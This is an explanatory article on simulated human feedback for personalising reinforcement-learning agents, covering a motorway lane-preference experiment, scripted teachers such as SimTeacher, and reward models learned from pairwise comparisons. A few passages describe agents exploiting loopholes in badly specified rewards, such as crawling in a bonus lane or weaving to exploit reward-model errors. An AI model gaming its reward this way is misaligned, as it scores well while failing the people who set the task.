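# Simulated human feedback for personalising reinforcement-learning agents

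## Why agents are personalised and why the user is often simulated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer decides what earns reward, but that reward may leave out what a particular user wants. Personalisation means adapting the agent to that user, which requires the user's feedback. In many studies, a program called a simulated user takes the person's place and scores or compares the agent's behaviour.

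In *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024) trained an agent to drive through traffic on a simulated motorway as fast as possible without hitting anything. They then supposed that its user wanted it to keep to the third lane. The original training did not favour that lane, and the resulting agent spent about 11 of every 50 time steps there, so it drove well but did not do what this user wanted.

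At each step in the driving example, the agent observes a *state*, here 26 numbers that give its own lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It then takes an *action*: change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that is higher for speed and lower for a collision. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the policy trained for speed and safety alone is the *task policy*.

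One drive, which ends after 50 steps or at a crash, is an episode. The sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. When a lorry blocks the road ahead, moving over has a higher Q-value than carrying on. An open second lane and an equally open third lane have much the same Q-value under the task reward, and that indifference is what the user wants to change.

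Often nobody can write down the reward that would make an agent behave as the user wants. Researchers then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much the user values each step or trajectory, and train the agent on its predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats learning the reward separately from the policy as the standard form of the method.

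### Why not simply retrain

The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for the third lane and train the agent again, but somebody has to decide how much speed the third lane is worth and whether it still matters when the lane is full of lorries. A user may have firm opinions on both points but no formula for either. Mistakes also matter because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, agents exploit loopholes in badly specified rewards and score highly without doing what the designer intended. If the lane bonus is too large, for example, the car could crawl along in the third lane because the bonus outweighs the reward it loses by driving slowly.

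Retraining also requires many new trials in the environment for every new user, which takes time and energy. Multi-objective reinforcement learning methods pursue several aims at once, but they need a reward for each aim during training, and the user usually arrives after that. A reward model supplies the missing formula, but the agent may still need new trials to learn from it. Palattuparambil and colleagues avoid these trials by scoring trajectories saved from the original training. They infer a second policy from the scores and combine it with the task policy, a technique known as policy fusion.

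Recent robots accept instructions in words, but they can complete a task without following the user's wishes about how to do it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October 2026, tested six vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model received a household task in simulation and a wish about how to do it, such as moving faster or picking up a mug by its handle. None had been trained on such wishes. The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a wish about motion and 100% of those with a wish about handling, but its "preference satisfaction" scores were 24.38% and 25%, respectively.

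The benchmark grades each episode 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well the behaviour fits the wish, changes the grade to 0 if the task fails, and averages the results. Since 24.38 is 97.5 × ¼ and 25 is 100 × ¼, successful episodes earned an average grade of ¼ in both cases. Probably nearly all of them received that grade, so the scores should not be read as the robot honouring a quarter of the wishes, though an average cannot rule out a mixture of zeros and full marks. Li and colleagues conclude that the model finishes its tasks while ignoring the wish.

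π0.5 did even worse with wishes that changed the choice of object, such as a liking for red things. It completed only 19.12% of those tasks, because a robot that ignores such a wish picks up the wrong object and fails. A version of π0.5 tuned on demonstrations of the wishes reached a satisfaction score of 82.48% across all three kinds, but the score dropped to 28.36% when the furniture and objects were in an unfamiliar layout. So these models needed more than a stated wish, and demonstrations helped mainly in familiar scenes. A program, rather than users watching the robot, graded all these results by measuring trajectories and using a vision-language model to inspect images.

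### Two meanings of "preference"

The word "preference" is confusing in this literature because it has two technical meanings. For Kaufmann and colleagues, and in most work on learning from human feedback, a preference is a judgement about which of two segments is better. For Palattuparambil and colleagues, it is a wish to seek something out, while a wish to stay away from something is an "avoidance". A user who hates the first lane can therefore express an avoidance by giving preferences in the comparison sense.

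Here, *preference feedback* means positive scores for behaviour the user wants, such as driving in the third lane. *Avoidance feedback* means negative scores for behaviour the user does not want, and *mixed feedback* is the sum of the two. A *pairwise comparison* is a label that picks the better of two segments.

### What simulation buys and what it costs

The most obvious reason to simulate the user is that these methods need a lot of feedback. In the motorway experiment, the learner needed scores for 2,000 trajectories, which a program can produce in moments. At ten seconds a drive, a person would spend about five and a half hours scoring them for a single preference, and would have to start again for the next one.

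Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list cost, time, variability between people and the difficulty of repeating an experiment among the problems of human trials. Participants learn the task as they go, get tired or bored, and carry what they learned with one agent into the trial of the next. A simulated user is a program, so researchers can reset it and choose its faults. Bignold and colleagues chose the faults of their simulated users in experiments with Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one.

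Their simulated adviser approved any action that accelerated the car in its current direction of travel and disapproved of the opposite. They made 36 versions, varying the adviser's accuracy and availability separately from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran each version 100 times for 100 episodes, or 360,000 episodes in total. Learning deteriorated quickly as accuracy fell, with the largest effect at 40%, where the adviser was wrong more often than right. Accurate advice helped even when it was rarely available. They could not have held a human adviser to an exact error rate or kept one for thousands of runs.

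Simulation also gives researchers a correct answer to measure the agent against. A simulated user can compute its scores from a *hidden reward*, a function that the learning agent cannot see. After training, researchers evaluate the agent on that function and know how close it came to the correct answer. They cannot look up such a function for a real person. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how researchers instead rely on ratings, questionnaires and further comparisons, all of which add their own noise.

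The drawback of simulating the user is that the agent is tested against the simulator's assumptions. In the motorway experiment, the simulated user scored each drive by counting, without error, the number of times the car met the lane preference. The researchers then judged the personalised agent by the average number of steps it spent in the desired lane. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can recover a count from examples of that count. This is useful because a method that fails under such easy conditions is unlikely to do better with people. Success is much weaker evidence that the method would work for a driver who likes the third lane only when it is clear, or who marks one drive down because the previous one was so smooth.

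Palattuparambil and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They expect real scorers to tire, to label fewer trajectories, and to be swayed by those they have just watched. In an initial check, performance dropped as labels became scarcer. Even with more realistic noise, a simulated user must contain at least part of a solution before it can give any advice. The Mountain Car adviser worked because a simple rule for climbing the hill was already known. Bignold and colleagues therefore restrict simulated users to testing agents on existing problems, and regard them as a preliminary to human trials.

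### Where the practice came from

Researchers simulated users long before they personalised reinforcement-learning agents. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) dates user simulation to information retrieval in the 1970s. Builders of expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge, later used simulated experts to compare ways of extracting that knowledge. A real expert learns from each session, which distorts the next comparison.

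Recorded conversations could cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a spoken-dialogue system might face. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) puts the typical collection of annotated dialogues at around a thousand, while one research group was working with some 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states. From the late 1990s, researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the user to recorded conversations. They used reinforcement learning to train the dialogue manager, the component that decides what the system says next, through simulated conversations with the model. The dialogue manager could then try strategies that appeared nowhere in the recordings.

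After about a decade of such work, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues noted that researchers rarely tested the learned strategies on real users (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still named the gap between simulators and humans as the main limitation of the approach.

Interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person guides the agent while it learns, developed alongside this work. Early systems in the 2000s took rewards or advice directly from people, and in 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from qualitative judgements such as pairwise comparisons. As in the earlier work, researchers found human feedback expensive and hard to repeat, so they also simulated the user, though Bignold and colleagues complained in 2021 that there was no agreed method for doing so.

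### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Researchers use simulated users to test algorithms, to supply training data, and to stand in for particular people. A simulated user that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Surveys of the field usually separate using simulated users for testing from using them for training. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists both uses, along with studying user behaviour itself. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) points out that close resemblance to people may matter most when the simulator generates training data, while in evaluation it is often more important that researchers can understand why the simulator responded as it did.

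Bernard and Balog define the difference precisely for conversational systems that help people find information. A simulator for training should have a policy as similar as possible to that of real users, while a simulator for testing should predict how well a system will perform with them. Suppose two systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with people. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but only the second estimates the gap between them well. When Bernard and Balog compared actual simulators, they found several cases in which one simulator was better than another by the training standard but worse by the testing standard.

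Standing in for a particular person is a stricter demand than either, and the dialogue researchers did not attempt it. Schatzmann and colleagues state that their user models are meant to help develop a system, not to capture the precise characteristics of an individual. Personalisation, however, depends on those characteristics. A thousand simulated drivers could match a thousand real ones in every total, with the right share favouring the third lane and the right share avoiding the first. Each could still prefer the wrong lane for the driver it represents, and the totals would not reveal the error. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns of this problem and argues for checking each simulated user against the particular person it represents. This matters more now that researchers can ask a large language model to play a named individual.

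Experiments on personalised agents often combine these uses in a single program. In the motorway experiment, the simulated driver labels the training data and also sets the standard by which the researchers judge the result. No real driver will use the trained agent, so the experiment as a whole tests an algorithm. It would be evidence about a particular driver only if that driver's own scores followed the simulated driver's rule.

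## How a simulated user produces feedback

The simplest kind of simulated user counts visits. In the motorway experiment by Palattuparambil and colleagues, a visit is one step in the lane the user prefers or wants to avoid. Suppose a car spends 12 steps of a 50-step drive in the first lane, 27 in the second and 11 in the third. A user who prefers the third lane scores the drive +11, and a user who wants to avoid the first lane scores it −12. Mixed feedback adds the two scores, giving −1.

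The hidden reward behind these scores is either +1 for every step in the wanted lane or −1 for every step in the unwanted one, and the score is the undiscounted return. The order of the steps therefore does not affect the score. Eleven steps in a row in the third lane score 11, and so do eleven separate one-step visits. Cutting a trajectory into pieces does not change the total either. In the video game Pong, where an episode can last 1,000 steps, Palattuparambil and colleagues scored 50-step snippets instead of whole games. A person might well judge twenty snippets differently from one long game.

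The rule also doesn't account for why a drive was short. A car that crashes after three steps in the second lane has spent no time in the first, so its avoidance score is 0, which is higher than the −12 of the complete drive above. The count is correct, but few people would rate the crash higher. The simulated user's feedback does not cover safety, which is left entirely to the task policy.

### Comparing two segments

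A score like +11 assumes that people can put a consistent number on a drive. Many methods ask for pairwise comparisons instead, and a widely used program for producing them is SimTeacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. SimTeacher is a scripted teacher, which means that it computes its answers from a known reward function by a fixed rule. It takes two segments of equal length, adds up the hidden reward in each, and then works through four steps:

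1. **Skip.** If even the better segment has a return below a threshold, δ_skip, the program gives no label. This imitates a person who finds nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. **Tie.** If the two returns differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, the program labels the segments equally good.
3. **Choice.** Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the segment with the higher return.
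4. **Mistake.** With probability ε, it reverses the label.

The odds in the third step come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(βG_A) / [exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B)]

G = γ^(H−1)r₁ + γ^(H−2)r₂ + … + r_H

Here r₁ to r_H are the hidden rewards in a segment of H steps. The "rationality constant" β sets how strongly a difference in return affects the choice. At β = 0 the program picks either segment with equal probability. As β increases towards infinity, the probability that it picks the segment with the higher G approaches 1.

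If two segments have returns of 3 and 2, and β and γ are both 1, the program picks the better one with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73.1%. With an error rate ε of 10%, it also reverses one label in ten on average. The label is right if the program picks the better segment and does not reverse the label, or picks the worse one and does. The chance of a correct label is therefore 0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.1, or 68.5%.

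In an ordinary return, the discount γ shrinks later rewards, but SimTeacher uses it to shrink earlier ones, imitating a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 1, the reward sequence (3, 0, 0) beats (0, 0, 2) by 3 to 2. With γ = 0.8, the first sequence's reward shrinks to 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so the second is preferred. Lee and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which would not change which sequence is preferred in this example. Over the 50-step segments of their walking tasks, however, it puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps.

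The two thresholds use undiscounted returns whatever the value of γ. A program with every fault switched on would therefore discount the start of a clip when choosing a winner, but count it in full when deciding whether to skip.

#### Why the settings depend on the scale of the rewards

A fixed skip threshold would be stricter in tasks with smaller rewards, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of the agent's current average reward over the length of one segment. If an agent averages 400 over a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step segment earns about 20 and the threshold is 2. If the average rises to 800, the threshold rises to 4. As the agent improves, the program therefore requires more reward to avoid a skip and treats larger differences as ties.

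The parameter β controls how reliably a simulated user picks the segment with the higher return, but its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. With β set to 1, a user comparing returns of 3 and 2 picks the better segment 73.1% of the time. If every reward is ten times larger, the returns become 30 and 20, and the figure rises to 99.995%. The same β can therefore describe a careless user in one task and a nearly perfect one in another. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, divides each return by the length of the segment and sets β to 5. For ten-step segments with returns of 3 and 2, this rule picks the better one only 62.2% of the time, less often than a β of 1 does with undivided returns, so a larger β does not always mean a more reliable user.

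Lee and colleagues tested six versions of SimTeacher. One makes no errors, and each of the others adds a single fault, which isolates that fault's effect. The faults are noisy choice (β = 1), a 10% mistake rate, skipping, ties, and recency (γ = 0.9). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher with only one fault may not match real human behaviour, and they suggest combining several faults for a more complex teacher.

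*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the scheme to many simulated users. Each user answers yes or no about one segment at a time, so the program compares the segment's score with a threshold instead of with another segment's score. The paper sets two levels for each fault. At the harsher level, β drops to 0.5, the recency discount drops to 0.85, and the mistake rate doubles to 20%.

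### Where the errors fall

Noisy choice resembles a person who cannot decide between two similar clips, so it produces wrong labels mostly when the returns are close. With β = 1, the program picks the worse segment 26.9% of the time when the returns are 3 and 2, but only 0.03% of the time when they are 10 and 2. Mistakes resemble pressing the wrong key and are equally likely on any pair, so a 10% mistake rate flips a tenth of the labels in both cases. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that such mistakes corrupt easy comparisons as well as hard ones, and so create labels that fit no reward function.

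Neither kind depends on what the segments look like, although people probably find some differences harder to spot than others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant ε with a function N of the two trajectories. If T is the chance that an expert would choose trajectory A, the non-expert chooses it with probability

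T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N

With N fixed at 0.1, this is the same calculation that gave 68.5% above. In one of their versions, errors become more likely as the trajectories become more alike. Their example sets N to 1 divided by the squared distance between the trajectories, capped at 1, so a squared distance of 20 gives a 5% error rate and a squared distance of 2 gives 50%.

In this example, when the squared distance between two clips is 1 or less, N is 1 and the label is always wrong. A person who could not tell the clips apart would guess and be right half the time. They would have to know the right answer to get every label wrong. Limiting N to a maximum of ½ would model confusion better.

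Another version ties errors to differences in the torque at a robot's joints, on the reasoning that jerky movement looks unstable and is hard to assess. A third reverses the labels on which the reward model is least certain. This tests the learning method severely but is a poor guide to human error, since people cannot see how certain the model is. Simulating patterned errors is still useful because they are harder to filter out than random ones. A method designed to remove random errors did much worse under some of these patterns.

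### Ratings, demonstrations and stops

People can also rate a segment, show the agent what to do, or stop it when it goes wrong. Baur and colleagues simulate all three kinds of feedback from the same hidden reward they use for comparisons.

For ratings, the program first computes the average reward per step in every segment of a pool. It then places four cutpoints at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, which divide the pool into five equal groups. Finally it draws the rating at random. If R is the segment's average reward and ψ_k is the cutpoint above rating k, the chance of that rating is

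P(rating = k) = σ(ψ_k − R) − σ(ψ_(k−1) − R), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The lowest category has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit. If the cutpoints are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a segment averages 9, it receives a 5 with probability 73.1%, a 4 with probability 22.2%, a 3 with probability 4.1%, and a 1 or 2 with probability below 1%.

This formula has no β to adjust, so the scale of the rewards alone determines how erratic the ratings are. If every number in the example is ten times smaller, the same segment receives a 5 52.5% of the time and a 1 33.2% of the time. An attentive person would not give one of the best drives in the pool the lowest mark that often.

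*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 1 to 10 and divides the range of returns into bands of equal width. The ratings can differ sharply from those based on percentile cutpoints when a few segments are far better than the rest. Suppose five drives have returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and are rated on a five-point scale without noise. Equal-width bands give the first four drives a 1 and the last a 5, which preserves the large gap but hides the order of the weaker drives. Percentile cutpoints rate the drives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which keeps their order but hides the size of the gap.

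Metz and colleagues use β for the size of the noise, so a larger β means a less reliable user, the opposite of its meaning in SimTeacher. For ratings, the noise has a standard deviation of 10β before truncation, so β = 0.1 shifts a typical rating by about one point.

A demonstration requires more knowledge than a rating because the simulated user has to choose actions. Baur and colleagues first train an expert agent on the hidden reward. The expert supplies Q*(s, a), the Q-value of action a in state s if every later action is the best available. The demonstrator then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β is 10 in small grid worlds and 5 in the other tasks.

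If two actions have Q* values of 1 and 0.8, a simulated demonstrator with β = 10 takes the better one 88.1% of the time, and one with β = 5 takes it 73.1% of the time. If the demonstrator with β = 10 faced this choice ten times, it would choose correctly all ten times with a probability of only 28%. The simulated demonstrator makes an independent random draw at each step, whereas real demonstrators often make errors in the same place each time, for example because they never learned a manoeuvre.

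Metz and colleagues add noise to demonstrations differently, by randomly shifting the recorded states and actions, which may produce a sequence of states that could never occur in the environment. They also simulate corrections. A trained expert starts from the same state as the agent did, and the program keeps the new segment only if it earns more reward than the original. The simulated user's corrections are therefore always improvements, while a person's correction might make things worse.

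The rule for stops imitates a supervisor who loses patience. At each step, the program computes the regret, which is how much worse the agent's action was than the best one available:

Δ_t = max_b Q*(s_t, b) − Q*(s_t, a_t)

It adds this to a running total C_t that fades over time, and the total sets the chance of a stop at that step:

C_t = ρC_(t−1) + Δ_t

h_t = 1 − exp(−λC_t)

Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1, so only a tenth of the total carries over to the next step. Suppose λ is 1, and the agent acts perfectly, makes an error with a regret of 1, and then acts perfectly again. The totals for the three steps are 0, 1 and 0.1, and the chances of a stop are 0, 63.2% and 9.5%. A supervisor that has not reacted to a mistake within a step or two almost certainly never will. Repeated small errors also lead to stops. Ten consecutive errors with a regret of 0.1 each give a 67% chance of at least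 one stop, the same as the single large error and the step after it combined.

To set the sensitivity λ, the program finds the highest running total in each segment of the pool, takes the median of these peaks, and divides 1 by that median. A moment when the running total reaches the median has a 63.2% chance of causing a stop. If every regret in the pool doubled, λ would halve and the stops would be just as frequent. The simulated stops, like the ratings, therefore depend on how a segment compares with the rest of the pool. A human supervisor would presumably stop a real robot more often if it became more dangerous.

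### Which human traits the rules leave out

Bignold and colleagues list seven characteristics of human advice that a simulated user might need to reproduce:

- **Accuracy:** how well the advice fits the situation.
- **Availability:** whether the person responds at all, and in time.
- **Concept drift:** a shift in what the person or the agent is trying to achieve.
- **Reward bias:** a habit of giving mostly praise or mostly criticism.
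- **Cognitive bias:** preconceptions about the agent or the task that lead a person to advise on some parts and neglect others.
- **Knowledge level:** how much of the task the person understands, and in what depth.
- **Latency:** the delay before the advice arrives, which can attach it to the wrong action.

Late or missing feedback is easy to script. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulates an observer who watches an agent in a maze, giving +1 if a move brings it closer to the goal and −1 if it does not. The feedback arrives at once with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The observer also stays silent at random and leaves for good at a set time. The program measures distance as though the maze had no walls, so the observer gives −1 to correct moves when the only route leads away from the goal for a few steps.

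The table compares the main rules by Bignold and colleagues' list.

| Trait | Visit counting | SimTeacher | Baur and colleagues | Arakawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact | Noisy choices and random reversals | Noise in every kind of feedback | Exact by its own rule |
| Availability | Always answers | Skips pairs in which both segments are poor | Always answers when asked | Random silence, then departure |
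| Concept drift | None | None | None | None |
| Reward bias | None | None | Adjustable readiness to stop | None |
| Cognitive bias | None | None | None | None |
| Knowledge level | Complete | Complete | Complete, including the best action | Ignores walls |
| Latency | None | None | A stop can follow a step or so late | Up to two steps |

The gaps in the table are not hard to fill. Bignold and colleagues suggest producing concept drift by changing the relative weight of two objectives during training, and limiting the simulated user's knowledge by restricting its advice to certain states. For cognitive bias, they propose using a partly trained agent as the adviser. If two routes to a goal are equally good, such an agent may have learned to favour one, and its advice will pass that preference on to the learner.

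Bignold and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of model. A *probabilistic* model reproduces proportions observed in real users, so if people took an action 40% of the time, the program does too. A *heuristic* model follows fixed rules, as the visit counter does. A *stochastic* model draws from a random distribution to represent behaviour that fluctuates over time. SimTeacher and the programs in *MAVRL* combine fixed rules with random draws. None of these programs is probabilistic in this sense, because researchers chose the error rates instead of measuring them.

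#### Three tests of a simulated user

Bignold and colleagues judge whether a simulated user is realistic by three principles borrowed from research on spoken dialogue. *Consistency* means the simulated user never does anything its intended user would not do. *Completeness* means it can do everything the intended user might do. *Variation* means it behaves like real users, including occasional outliers, rather than always like the average one.

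The visit counter breaks the principle of consistency when it scores an early crash above a safe drive. SimTeacher with a 10% mistake rate also breaks it, because it sometimes chooses a robot that falls over instead of one that walks well. On completeness, the visit counter cannot decline a question. SimTeacher can decline only when both segments are poor, while a real user might also decline because the two segments were good in different ways.

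Variation is the hardest of the three requirements to satisfy. The visit counter always gives the same trajectory the same score, so it has no variation. Random errors produce outliers, but these are equally likely for every user and at every moment. No simulated user would be consistently strict or become careless after an hour.

#### Tiredness and the previous clip

Some human habits are missing from both the programs and the list of seven characteristics. One is that earlier trajectories can influence a later score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) found an effect of this kind in an experiment where 240 workers scored five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The same item's average score varied with its position. The two weakest items scored lower when they came later, and the best item scored somewhat higher.

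According to the paper, people rate cautiously at first, in case something more extreme is still to come, and spread their scores out once they have seen the range. A visit counter gives a drive with 11 steps in the third lane a score of 11, whether it rates that drive first or last. The rating programs described above have the whole pool of segments before they give their first rating, so their ratings have no cautious phase.

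Comparisons avoid some of this trouble because people do not have to settle on a scale, but order still matters. *FARPLS* (2024), which presents a system that helps people compare robot trajectories, found that participants struggled with pairs of similar trajectories before they had settled on their criteria, and wanted clearly different pairs first. SimTeacher applies the same criteria to every pair. The FARPLS system also monitors how consistent each person's answers are, as an indirect measure of attention and fatigue.

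People's feedback also depends on the agent's recent behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which the agent's current policy influenced the numbers people gave it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a trainer who praises an agent warmly for a slightly better action, then stops once the agent does it reliably. Such a trainer might reward the car for going from 11 steps in the third lane to 20, then say nothing when it keeps to 20, whereas a visit counter would award 20 points every time. SimTeacher's thresholds rise as the agent improves, but they only determine when it skips a pair or declares a tie, not which segment wins.

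*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) doubts that Arakawa and colleagues' distance rule represents human feedback well. People tend to give more praise than criticism, and their standards change with time and with the agent's behaviour. Adding a delay and a few random silences to the rule does not reproduce these patterns.

A programmer could write any of these habits into a simulated user. The program could raise ε with each label to imitate tiredness. It could also subtract a tenth of the previous clip's score from the current one to imitate that clip's influence, so that a drive worth 11 would get only 7 after a drive worth 40. But the right rate and fraction would have to be measured in real people, and made-up values would make the program more complicated without making it more realistic.

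### The objection to noisy rationality

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to the assumption behind most of these programs that people choose according to a Boltzmann distribution. This is the exponential formula that SimTeacher uses to choose a segment and Baur and colleagues' demonstrator uses to choose an action. It describes somebody who knows exactly what they want but sometimes fails to pick it. Lindner and El-Assady argue that real people are biased as well as noisy, and that a realistic model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

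Human feedback is *personal* because it depends on who gives it. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can perhaps only judge the result. Feedback is also *contextual*, since a doctor may assess an AI system's output more carefully than somebody using an assistant on a phone, and *dynamic*, since it changes as people learn, tire or lose interest. B-Pref has been called a promising step, but criticised because the mistakes it simulates are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

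Collecting more labels can correct for noise in a simulated user's feedback, but not for bias. Consider the simulated user that labels a pair correctly 68.5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority of 101 labels on that pair will be right more than 99.9% of the time. By contrast, a user whose only fault is the recency rule with γ = 0.8 chooses (0, 0, 2) over (3, 0, 0) every time, so further labels would repeat the error. A method that copes well with random mistakes may therefore fail with a user who consistently gives too little weight to the start of a clip.

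The criticism matters most when researchers use a simulated user to predict how well an agent will suit real people, because the prediction depends on which faults people have and how large they are. It matters less when they test whether an algorithm breaks, because SimTeacher's recency setting already introduces a bias, even if nobody took its value from human data. Metz and colleagues likewise call for studies with people to find suitable noise levels for each kind of feedback.

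More realistic simulated users would also make learning harder. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly because they keep the learning problem manageable. With a Boltzmann user, a learner can infer the reward that probably produced the user's choices. If the user's standards also drift, and depend on the last clip and the agent's recent progress, the same choices fit many different rewards, and the learner has to infer the user's habits as well as their wishes.

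## How a reward model is learned from sampled trajectories

A reward model estimates how much each step of a trajectory is worth to the user, which the agent needs for training. Researchers fit the model either to scores for whole trajectories, such as a simulated driver's rating of a drive, or to pairwise comparisons, such as the driver's choice between two clips. Both kinds of label cover many steps at once, so the learner has to infer which ones the user liked.

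### Fitting rewards to pairwise comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for most later work. Its reward model is a neural network that takes one observation and one action and outputs a reward. The sum of the rewards in a segment is the segment's predicted return. The Bradley–Terry formula, with β set to 1 and no discounting, turns the predicted returns of segments A and B into P̂(A beats B), the predicted probability that the user picks A.

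SimTeacher uses the same formula to produce labels from a hidden reward. The learner works backwards, looking for rewards that make the labels as probable as possible. To do so, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P̂(A beats B) + μ_B log P̂(B beats A)]

If the user picks A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. A tie sets both to ½, and the learner discards any pair the user cannot compare.

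With predicted returns of 2 for A and 1 for B, the model gives A a 73.1% chance of winning. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the user picks A and 1.31 if the user picks B. When the user picks A, training pushes the predicted reward of every step in A up and of every step in B down, all with equal strength. One label is therefore not enough to tell which step made A better. That becomes clear only over many labels, as steps in the third lane appear more often in winning clips than in losing ones.

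The reward model also does not account for the order of steps. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, point out that it estimates each step's reward independently and adds the results. It therefore cannot represent a preference for overtaking before moving to the third lane, unless the state records that the car has already overtaken.

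Christiano and colleagues allow for careless answers by assuming that the user responds at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9P̂ + 0.05. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to reversing 5% of labels. If the model predicts a ten-point lead for A and the user presses the wrong key, the label adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10 and changes the model much less.

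### Acting, asking and refitting

In Christiano and colleagues' method, three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment and adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to the user.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They labelled less than 1% of the agent's experience. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped to stop the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. If the model mistakenly gave a high reward for weaving between lanes, for example, the agent would soon start weaving. People would then see clips of the weaving, and their labels would correct the model.

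The drawback of this loop is that the reward keeps changing while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need a great deal of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date, since a step in the third lane that the reward model scored at 0.1 might score 0.8 after another fifty labels. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

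PEBBLE also delays the first question, because an untrained agent moves at random and its clips show so little coherent behaviour that they are hard to judge. The agent spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without feedback. During this time it earns a temporary reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest stored state, so it earns more in unfamiliar states.

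#### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The simplest way to choose questions is *uniform sampling*, which draws pairs of segments at random. *Uncertainty sampling* draws a large random batch and keeps the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict. One version measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. Another version, *disagreement sampling*, trains several reward models and keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most.

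Entropy sampling and disagreement sampling can choose different pairs. Suppose three reward models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that segment A is preferred in one pair, and all predict 50% in another. The average is 50% for both pairs, so entropy calculated from the average is the same. Disagreement sampling chooses only the first pair, because the models agree on the second. If the segments in the second pair really are equally good, the models' predictions are already correct and a label would add little information.

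A user with noisy choice also makes the most errors on close pairs, so a sampling rule that favours these pairs will tend to collect more wrong labels than uniform sampling. The B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes an alternative, coverage-based sampling, which chooses pairs spread widely across the batch. It also includes a hybrid that applies coverage-based sampling after uncertainty sampling.

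Ideally, the program would choose the question whose answer would improve the agent most. Finding that question is impractical because it requires averaging over all the trajectories the updated policy might produce. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule a crude approximation, and found that it made learning worse on some tasks.

### Splitting a score between steps

A visit counter gives a whole drive a single score. If a 50-step drive scores 11, splitting the score evenly gives every step 0.22, including those in the wrong lane. Palattuparambil and colleagues instead use return decomposition, which *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced for tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it.

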